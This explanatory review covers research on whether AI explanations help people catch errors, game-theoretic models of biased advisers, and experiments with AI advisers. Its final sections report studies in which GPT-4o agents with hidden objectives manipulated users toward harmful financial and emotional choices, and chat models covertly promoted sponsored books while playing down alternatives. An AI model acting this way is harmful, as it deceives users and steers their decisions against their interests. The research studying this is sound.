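If explanations mainly save effort, their benefit should depend on how much effort checking takes. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. In harder mazes, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to verify reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, so they are more likely to engage if an explanation reduces that effort.

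The reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *C* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If each mistake costs $200 and a check catches half of them, a check is worth up to $10 of the judge's time when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and up to $1 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. A sensible judge will therefore check a more accurate AI less often and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. An explanation that makes checking faster can offset this.

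Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of difficulty. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon, teacher or psychologist. All saw an AI's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it. The researchers rated a biography as difficult if people without AI help disagreed about the answer. They analysed only the 14 biographies the AI got wrong.

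For easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones people with the highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions. A reader who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon can reject the prediction "psychologist", even if a few words are highlighted to support it. When the biography leaves readers unsure, they have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

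The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Difficulty significantly changed the highlights' effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions (P = 0.039), but not their effect on accuracy (P = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people in both groups accepted more wrong answers than people without AI chose. Because the researchers did not analyse correct predictions, their results do not show whether the highlights helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones or just made them more sceptical of the AI on easy decisions.

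The results are still consistent with those from the mazes. A complicated maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a path drawn through it crosses a wall. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, and more effort may not produce a clear answer. So an explanation that saves effort helps with the maze, but the reader of the biography needs more information or knowledge.

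### Evidence and logic questions

One way to give a judge more information is to show her the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, and each verdict came with two documents they could open on the same screen. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called it false, and one document showed that the claim came from a misleading quotation. The full quotation said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A reader can see that the document contradicts the claim without knowing any engineering, though she still has to trust the document.

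Participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. They used the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation measurably changed these rates. But 83 percent of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence.

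The gap of 38 percentage points is larger than any in Si's fact-checking experiment. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because participants who declined a verdict in the newer one chose to "do more research" without having to give their own answer. All participants in the newer experiment had the documents, so it does not show how much the documents helped. The researchers told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable but removed the sources' names. Some participants then treated documents with statistics as more credible, though false documents can contain statistics too.

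In logic questions, the reader already has all the facts she needs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to four groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone saw predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60 percent of the questions.

| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
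|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the deference baseline of 60 percent. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the improvement did not come only from accepting the AI's answers more often. An LSAT question includes the facts needed to answer it, so readers could check the reasoning against the text without knowing any law. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

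The expert explanations also addressed questions that readers could check against the text, yet they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. Being able to check was therefore not enough by itself, and the experiment does not show what made ChatGPT-5's explanations better. The groups were small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of the two.

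Cohen and colleagues got a different result with RAVEN puzzles, which ask people to find the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. Among 100 participants, those working alone got 24.6 percent right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The AI's accuracy was again 60 percent. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's prediction made no reliable difference. People with written explanations accepted 84 percent of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16 percent of its wrong ones, although the differences between groups in these rates could be due to chance. The groups also did not all get their predictions from the same AI model, so differences in the models' mistakes may have affected the comparison.

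In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered RAVEN puzzles alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. The prediction raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 percent. The explanations did not raise it further, but they made people more confident.

A RAVEN puzzle, like an LSAT question, contains everything a person needs to check the answer. But a written explanation may be harder to check for a RAVEN puzzle, because the reader has to match each sentence to a visual pattern. That would fit the idea that explanations help by saving effort, but it is an interpretation made after seeing the results. If researchers call an explanation verifiable only after they know it helped, no experiment could contradict Fok and Weld's theory. A proper test would have people rate how easily they can check each explanation before researchers measure its effect on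 decisions.

### Measuring how well explanations expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a standard measure of whether explanations help people recognise right and wrong answers. They call it balanced error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing an explanation. The same rater, or another one, then judges the answer with the explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the first judgement was correct. They then calculate the accuracy of the second judgements in each group and take the average:

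*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼(*v*<sub>right, first judgement correct</sub> + *v*<sub>right, first judgement incorrect</sub> + *v*<sub>wrong, first judgement correct</sub> + *v*<sub>wrong, first judgement incorrect</sub>).

A score of 1 means that raters with the explanation judged every answer correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. A rater who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, because she is correct about all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A rater who ignores the explanation and repeats her first judgement scores 0.5 too. Neither deferring to an accurate AI nor prior knowledge alone can therefore raise the score above 0.5, provided the same rater makes both judgements.

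Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for most of their tests, after comparing them with 19 undergraduates on solutions to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one. The models judged 55 percent correctly when they had neither an explanation nor time to reason. An explanation raised this to 84.8 percent and reasoning without an explanation raised it to 85 percent, so explanations helped these models about as much as reasoning did. The students apparently had enough skill to judge the answers without an explanation.

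Making the AI more accurate did not consistently make its mistakes easier to find. Further training raised the accuracy of two small models by as much as 56 percentage points on one set of problems, but their verifiability scores changed little. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability scores, mostly because raters had more trouble judging their wrong answers. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot because its explanations are more polished, or because it mainly gets difficult questions wrong. The scoring method only partly adjusts for difficulty, so it cannot fully separate these two causes.

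Two methods that added information improved the scores, but changing the style of explanations or adding words that matched the model's confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared an answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they rewrote explanations using the results of an outside fact-check. This supports the idea that judges need something to compare an explanation with, although the main evidence comes from AI raters. The fact-checking method also depends on someone else having verified the facts. Developers can instead train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

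### Is checking easier than answering?

Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of some mathematical problems that take very long to solve but little time to check. Similarly, finding a way out of a maze may take many attempts, but following a marked path takes seconds. Whether a marked path helps people check the AI's answer depends on the question. If the AI must say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit does not show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit, but not from seeing only the path to the AI's choice.

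Judges cannot check the answers to some questions when they make a decision. For example, no explanation lets them verify whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

Checking can also take as much knowledge as answering. In Recchia's second experiment, people who researched their questions with GPT-4's answer did about as well as the ten who worked without it, so the result doesn't suggest that checking the answer was easier than finding one from scratch. Psychologists who study groups have similarly found that one member can convince the others of a correct solution only if the others know enough to recognise it, even if they couldn't have solved the problem themselves.

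Some answers to the same question are easier to check than others. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a dead end doesn't prove that it has none. A lawyer can likewise show that a rule has an exception by quoting it, but quoting one exception that doesn't apply doesn't show that none do. Much expert advice relies on negative claims, such as that two drugs do not interact.

Judges can sometimes check claims they cannot verify directly by asking questions. Computer scientists study this as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted adviser tries to convince a less capable judge who can ask unpredictable questions. In a standard example, a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to her, and the adviser claims that they have different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether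 she swapped them. If the colours differ, the adviser can always tell. An adviser shown identical balls can only guess, and will be right half the time. After enough correct answers in a row, the judge can be almost sure that the balls differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

To apply this idea to people, we need to allow for their mistakes. Let *s* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the judge performs correctly, and *e* the highest probability that she performs it incorrectly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one round is at most

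*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*.

If a true claim always passes a correct check, its chance of passing is at least 1 − *e*.

In the example with the balls, *s* is 0.5. Suppose the judge makes a mistake in one round out of ten, perhaps by forgetting whether she swapped the balls or by letting the adviser see her hands. A false claim then passes a round at most 55 percent of the time, and a true claim passes at least 90 percent of the time. How often she accepts each kind of claim after several rounds depends on how many passes she requires.

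| Rule for accepting the claim | True claims accepted, at least | False claims accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one round | 90% | 55% |
| Pass all five rounds | 59% | 5% |
| Pass at least 15 of 20 rounds | 99% | 6% |

If the judge demands a perfect score over five rounds, she may reject 41 percent of true claims because of her own mistakes. Using 20 rounds and allowing up to five failures lowers that share to about 1 percent and barely changes the maximum share of false claims she may accept.

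These figures assume that her mistakes in different rounds are independent. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that she has misunderstood the procedure and performs every round incorrectly, she could accept a false claim about 12 percent of the time after 20 rounds. More rounds could not guarantee a rate below 10 percent.

Ordinary explanations rarely allow such powerful checks. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss the false one 80 percent of the time, even if she checks each step perfectly. An adviser with something to gain may also reveal only the evidence that supports its answer, so every step the judge can check is true.

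## What can a judge learn from an adviser whose interests differ?

A judge who knows what her adviser stands to gain can allow for it, and economists have modeled how much she can then learn. Their models assume that both sides reason perfectly. Real judges don't, but the limits found in these models would apply even to a very clever judge. The results depend on whether the adviser can prove what he says and whether he must decide how to report before he knows the facts.

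### Talk the judge cannot verify

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such messages can convey when a well-informed adviser and the listener want somewhat different things.

A saver is deciding what share of her money to put into a fund. The best share for her, *ω*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only her adviser knows *ω*. He earns a commission, so he would like her to invest *ω* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, which she knows. If she invests *a*, her loss is (*a* − *ω*)² and his is (*a* − *ω* − *b*)².

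Let the bias be 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the saver believed every number, the adviser would do best to add 10 points to the truth. Knowing this, the saver would subtract 10, so the adviser would add 20, and so on. She therefore cannot trust exact numbers from him, though she can sometimes trust rough statements.

Suppose the adviser only ever names one of *N* ranges that together cover everything from 0 to 1, and the saver invests the midpoint of the range he names. He will name the right range every time only if, when *ω* falls exactly on a boundary *t*, he does not care which of the two neighbouring ranges he names. The amount he wants her to invest must then lie halfway between the two midpoints, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

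*t* + *b* = ½(*a*₁ + *a*₂).

Writing the midpoints in terms of the boundaries shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the shortest range has length *ℓ*, the lengths add up to

*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* must be greater than zero, *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can send at most two. He says "low" when the best share is below 30 percent and "high" when it is above, and she invests 15 percent or 65 percent in response. If the best share is 25 percent, he would like her to invest 35 percent, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "low". If the best share is 35 percent, he would like her to invest 45 percent, which is closer to 65, so he says "high". With a bias of 0.25, the left side is 1 for two messages, so he can tell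 her nothing, and she ignores him and invests half.

| Adviser's bias | Most messages possible | Saver's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 6 points |
| 4 points | 4 | 11 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 29 points |

The ranges are narrowest at the bottom, so the saver learns most when the adviser recommends something against his own interest. With a bias of 4 points, the bottom range covers 1 point and the top range covers 49.

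The judge's distrust also hurts the adviser. With a bias of 0.1, his average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if he could tell her the exact truth and she could rely on it. Both would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

The judge and adviser may not manage even the two messages. If the judge ignores whatever the adviser says, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, and she is then right to ignore him. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the outcome with the most messages if they had to choose before the adviser learned the facts. In that outcome, the judge also does better as their interests get closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) corrects errors in the original proof that outcomes of this kind exist, and the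 theorem still holds.

In this theory, an explanation that the judge cannot verify is just a longer message. When the question has only two options, the result can be worse than in the saver's case. An adviser who wants the judge to choose the first option regardless of which is correct will always recommend it, so she learns nothing from his recommendation or his reasons.

### When the adviser can prove the claim

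Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981. They assumed that an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever he reveals. The judge may then learn everything the adviser knows, even if he would prefer to keep her ignorant.

Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 5, each equally common, and sellers can show the certificate or hide it. If nobody showed one, buyers would assume the average grade, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then know that hidden grades were 3 or less, 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The average hidden grade would then be 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only the grade 1 certificates would stay hidden, and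 buyers would know it. Economists call this unravelling.

For every seller to disclose, buyers must know that a certificate exists, be able to read it, and assume the worst when they don't see it. Suppose half of all cars were never inspected, and sellers can't prove that theirs wasn't. Sellers with grades 3 to 5 still show their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 can now hide theirs and pass as sellers whose cars were never inspected. Buyers rate all the cars shown without a certificate at about 2.6 on average, so the owner of a grade 1 car benefits even though no seller has lied.

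A user who asks an AI system about a drug often doesn't know what evidence the system found. It may have read dozens of pages and quoted only three. If the answer cites no study on side effects, she can't conclude that the system left out an unfavorable one, because there may be no such study.

The argument also fails if the judge cannot read the proof. Raw data from a drug trial may settle the question for a statistician, but a layperson cannot tell them from invented figures. To her, the data are one more claim, so the adviser is again offering only cheap talk. A statistician could read the data for her, but then she needs a reason to trust the statistician.

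### Checking one fact of two

A judge may be able to verify some of what an adviser says, but not all of it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a judge who must accept or reject a request that depends on two facts and who can check only one of them. The adviser knows both facts and wants her to accept the request regardless of what they are. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of a candidate's two previous employers.

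Suppose the candidate's performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, her best strategy is to check the first job and hire him if that number is at least ½, and she will be wrong a quarter of the time.

The judge can do better by letting the candidate choose which job she checks, but only if she raises her standard. If she still required only ½, he would show her the better of his two jobs, and she would again be wrong a quarter of the time. If she requires ⅔, she is wrong one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule does better. Letting him choose helps her because a candidate with a strong record in either job can show it, and the higher standard makes up for his picking the better one.

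In some cases the judge should instead choose what to check herself, at random. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that the two witnesses against his client contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Suppose each witness independently gave one of three equally likely accounts, so they agree a third of the time. Hearing one account doesn't change the chance that they agree. The judge should ask the lawyer to state what each witness said, toss a coin to decide which one to question, and release the client if the lawyer described that testimony correctly. An honest lawyer always passes. If the witnesses agree, a lawyer who claims otherwise has to misdescribe at least one testimony, and she catches him at least half the time. Believing him without checking would give her a one-third chance of a mistake, and the random check reduces it to one sixth. A random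 check would not help if the lawyer had to show that the witnesses agreed. She could then do no better than reject his claim without checking, which would be wrong a third of the time.

A user could check an AI system by having it commit to several specific claims, then picking one at random to look up. This helps only if the answer depends on those claims and she can look them up.

One check cannot always prevent mistakes. Suppose the employer wants only candidates who did well in both jobs. Whichever job she asks about, someone who did well only in that job will pass as easily as someone who did well in both. Consider three kinds of candidate: those who did well in both jobs, only in the first, or only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein show that her chances of a mistake on each kind always add up to at least one. If the three kinds are equally common and there are no others, she will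 be wrong at least a third of the time. That is the worst case, since with two facts and one check she can always find a rule that is wrong no more than a third of the time.

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), by the same two economists, describes a judge who announces conditions that an acceptable story must meet, and an adviser who may answer with a false story. Such conditions can screen out bad requests only if people with a bad case find it harder to invent a story that fits, but a language model can invent one in seconds.

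### Honest reports from a chosen test

An adviser can also gain by choosing what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor decides which investigation to carry out and must then report the full result to a judge. He can get her to convict far more often than defendants are guilty, even though she knows how he chose the investigation and updates her beliefs correctly.

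The numbers in their example apply to any claim that is true 30 percent of the time. Suppose that 30 out of 100 food supplements do what their labels promise, and that a shopper buys a supplement only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of working. Without further information, she buys none. If the seller had every supplement tested perfectly, she would buy the 30 that work.

The seller does better with a worse test, one that all 30 good supplements pass and that 30 of the 70 useless ones pass too. Sixty supplements now pass, and half of those work, which is just enough for her to buy. She knows that 70 percent of supplements are useless and buys 60 percent of them anyway, and she is reasoning correctly. (When the odds are exactly even, the model assumes that she does what the seller wants. A slightly stricter test would remove the need for this assumption.)

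She buys 30 supplements that work and 30 that don't, and rejects 40 useless ones, so 70 of her 100 decisions are right. She would also have been right 70 times by rejecting everything. She nevertheless discriminates better with the test, because she accepts every good supplement and only 43 percent of the useless ones. Before the test, she accepted none of either kind. The test gave her information, but the seller designed it so that she would gain nothing from using it.

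How much she can learn from the seller's test depends on her own standard for buying. If the seller knew that she would buy only at 75 percent confidence, his best test would pass 40 supplements, 30 of them good. She would then be right 90 times out of 100. To achieve this accuracy, she must convince him beforehand that she will turn down a supplement with a 60 percent chance of working, even though she would prefer to buy it once she saw that result. The employer with one check gains from a higher standard for much the same reason.

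The result depends on the seller committing to a test before he knows how it will turn out and reporting the outcome whatever it is. The shopper also has to know which test he chose. If he could simply announce that a supplement had passed, he would say so about all 100, and she would go back to buying none. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) treats cheap talk, provable claims and Bayesian persuasion as special cases of one game, which makes them easy to compare. For the 100 supplements, the three cases compare as follows.

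| What the seller can do | Good ones she buys | Useless ones she buys | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only make claims | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| Prove that a good one works, if he chooses | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |
| Commit to a test in advance | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70% |

Commitment therefore increases what the judge learns if the adviser cannot prove anything, and reduces it if he can. When he can prove what he knows, unravelling makes him reveal everything unless he can commit to revealing less.

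### What people do in experiments

In laboratory versions of these games, advisers tend to reveal more than the theory predicts for people who care only about their own payoff, and judges often put too much weight on what they hear, even when they know the adviser's incentives. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) summarises the research, including a 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang based on Crawford and Sobel's game. Some studies have found instead that judges discount messages too much because they dislike risk or distrust people in general. As the theory predicts, though, advisers reveal less as their interests diverge from the judge's.

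One explanation is that people dislike lying, even to strangers they will never meet again. Kartik includes this in his model as a cost of lying, drawing on experiments such as one Uri Gneezy published in 2005. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment on biased recommendations, most participants had some limited aversion to lying, and the people they advised only partly discounted the recommendations. Chung and Harbaugh conclude that making the adviser's incentives transparent can improve communication but does not ensure unbiased advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) likewise note that people seem to discount biased advice too little even when the adviser has disclosed a conflict of interest.

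Trusting an adviser too much sometimes does little harm. In the earlier example, the saver's adviser has a bias of 10 points. If he adds 10 points to the truth and she believes him, she invests 10 points too much. Her typical error was 18 points in the best outcome available to two perfectly rational players. For any fixed bias below about 29 points, she does better by taking his inflated number at face value than by playing the game as the theory recommends.

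That reassurance doesn't hold when the adviser wants the same answer whatever the truth. A shopper who believed every claim about the 100 supplements would buy them all and be right 30 times, whereas buying none would make her right 70 times. The value of advice therefore depends largely on whether the adviser's interest influences it slightly or determines it completely, and a judge who doesn't know the interest can't tell which.

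### Language models in the adviser's role

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, June 2026) tested language models as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the true number, its own bias and the payoffs, and had to send one short message without explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, others told it that accurate and honest communication was important, and others did neither. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced 39,569 messages.

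The researchers scored how much each message revealed about the true number, from 0 if it gave no information to 1 if it identified the number. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

| Bias | Most that cheap talk can reveal in theory | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
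| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but at the highest bias they still revealed about 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so these scores do not mean that they told the truth. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so nearly all the replies to those prompts must have been inflated too. These reports still score as fully revealing because anyone who knows the bias can subtract it.

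The judge in the experiment was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to pairs of messages and true numbers. It learned to subtract the exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A person could learn to make the same correction only from past cases in which she had found out the right answer. If a saver took the message at face value, a model with a bias of 0.12 would lead her to invest 47 percent when 35 was best for her, which is exactly the result the model's payoff rule favoured.

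The researchers also tested whether the models could be strategically vague. They told each model how many ranges the most informative cheap talk would use, but not where to divide them. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5 percent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues interpret this as a capability that models have but do not use unless prompted.

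That interpretation needs some caution because the formula for the ranges is in many textbooks, and the models may have remembered it. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored that number and named a correct range, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The first analysis also missed the pattern because the software misread messages that named a range. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages directly, which is better evidence than the software's readings.

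Vagueness would not have helped the models anyway. When the judge has learned to correct for the bias, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 on average by revealing everything and 0.050 by naming ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vagueness helped them. The models' incentive was also only described in the prompt, and a model trained to earn commissions could behave quite differently.

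### Conversations with an AI system

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk describes AI advisers better than Bayesian persuasion does, because an AI system speaks after seeing the case and cannot commit to a way of reporting that others can verify. This is true of the system in a single conversation, but the company behind it chooses the training and instructions before any user asks a question, and the same model then answers millions of them. A company that set up a shopping assistant to search only certain sources and report faithfully what it found would be in much the same position as the seller who chooses a test.

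The user's position would differ from the shopper's because few users know how a company has configured its assistant. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision-makers who understand how their information is produced and respond to it rationally. The shopper in the model ended up no worse off than if she had ignored the seller, but only because she knew how weak the test was. If she had believed it was perfect, the seller could have used a test that every supplement passes, and she would have bought all 100.

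The judge in Crawford and Sobel's model also knows the adviser's bias exactly. If the adviser's incentive is hidden, she does not know the bias and may not suspect one at all. The theory then offers her little protection, and we need experiments to learn how people actually respond.

The adviser in these models also knows the truth, or at least how often claims of this kind are true, and how much it takes to convince the judge. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops part of this assumption, with an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how often defendants are guilty. A company with records of many users' decisions may know more about its judges than any prosecutor does. But AI systems also make honest mistakes, so a user who catches an error can't easily tell whether a hidden incentive caused it.

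In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying the model to persuasive AI, one participant objected that in most cases nobody could list every possible state of the world. The objection is fair for open questions, such as whether to change careers, but weaker for narrow ones, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. For open questions, we can still use the models to identify what an adviser might exploit, but not to calculate how much the judge will learn.

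Real conversations also last longer than one message. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note research suggesting that extended conversation can make talk more credible, as can reputation when the same adviser returns. A user can ask an AI system what evidence it found against its own answer. If the system could prove what it had searched, the user could hold its silence about the rest against it, as with the sellers who withhold their certificates. Usually the user has only the system's word for what it searched, which is also cheap talk.

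## How do hidden incentives change the advice people accept?

Researchers have run experiments in which an AI adviser pursues a goal hidden from participants. These experiments can show whether people's choices move towards that goal, whether people notice the incentive, and whether learning about it restores good decisions. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others, since a person may recognise a sales pitch and still follow it, or reject bad advice without suspecting a motive.

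### Purchases and personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to each make three everyday decisions with an AI agent's help. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

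Each decision came with four options and a description of an imaginary user's needs. The researchers had designed one option to be best. In the financial decisions, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the user's budget, and one with a low initial price but recurring fees. In the emotional decisions, the harmful options were to avoid the problem, to vent, and to blame oneself.

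Participants rated the options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral agent was told to give unbiased help. A second agent had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for getting the user to favour one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective and a list of eleven manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

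| Agent | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: ended with the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: ended with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 48.4% | 12.8% | 65.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 14.9% | 42.3% | 36.9% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 15.8% | 41.5% | 39.8% |

(The figures for the best option combine people who switched to it with people who already favoured it, and include some ties. People who moved from one harmful option to another count as having moved to a harmful option. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures from its results, which the table follows.)

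The hidden objective had a fairly large effect. Cohen's *h* measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large. Sabour and colleagues compared how often people moved to a harmful option with the hidden-objective agent and with the neutral one, and *h* was 0.68 in both kinds of decision. These comparisons treat each person's three decisions as independent, but an analysis that accounted for the link between them also found clear effects.

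Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to these results (*h* ≤ 0.06 between the two manipulative agents). However, besides its hidden goal, the agent without the list had information about each participant's personality and instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o could manipulate people without a list of tactics, but not that a hidden goal alone would have been enough.

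Few participants wrote that they had noticed signs of influence. After the financial decisions, 13 percent of people with the hidden-objective agent mentioned them, as did 29 percent of those whose agent also had the tactics. After the emotional decisions, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions. But participants who made financial decisions rated the neutral agent's soundness at 7.6 out of 10 and the hidden-objective agent's at 7.5, so perceived soundness could hardly have helped them tell honest advice from manipulation.

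The researchers collected the final ratings before revealing the manipulation at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing about the objective would have restored better choices. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary user and lost nothing if they chose badly.

### Sponsored products

A company could use similar methods to sell things. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which people talked with a GPT-4 shopping assistant before a hypothetical choice between two products. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, steered some people towards one product and some towards the other. The researchers estimate that about 36 percent of participants would have changed their choice if the assistant had steered them the other way.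 When asked, 61 percent said they had noticed an attempt to influence them. The steering still affected their choices, but less than it affected the choices of people who hadn't noticed.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested steering with a choice that participants believed was real. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 to receive after the experiment. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing without steering would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

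| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Model argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Model argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures how many of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, as a share of all the books they named. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, which is the main reason scores were low. When the model argued openly for the sponsored books, only 22 percent of participants reported any bias, but about 80 percent of the books those participants named were sponsored.

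Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference until the model argued for the sponsored books. It praised them at length, described the others briefly and flatly, and added warnings about the others, but it rarely invented facts. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did more to play down the alternatives. The models chose when to use each tactic, so this pattern doesn't prove that playing down the alternatives caused the choices. Checking the model's statements one by one would not reveal what it had left out.

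Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but about half the increase over the 20 percent baseline remained. Only 15 percent of people in this group reported noticing any bias.

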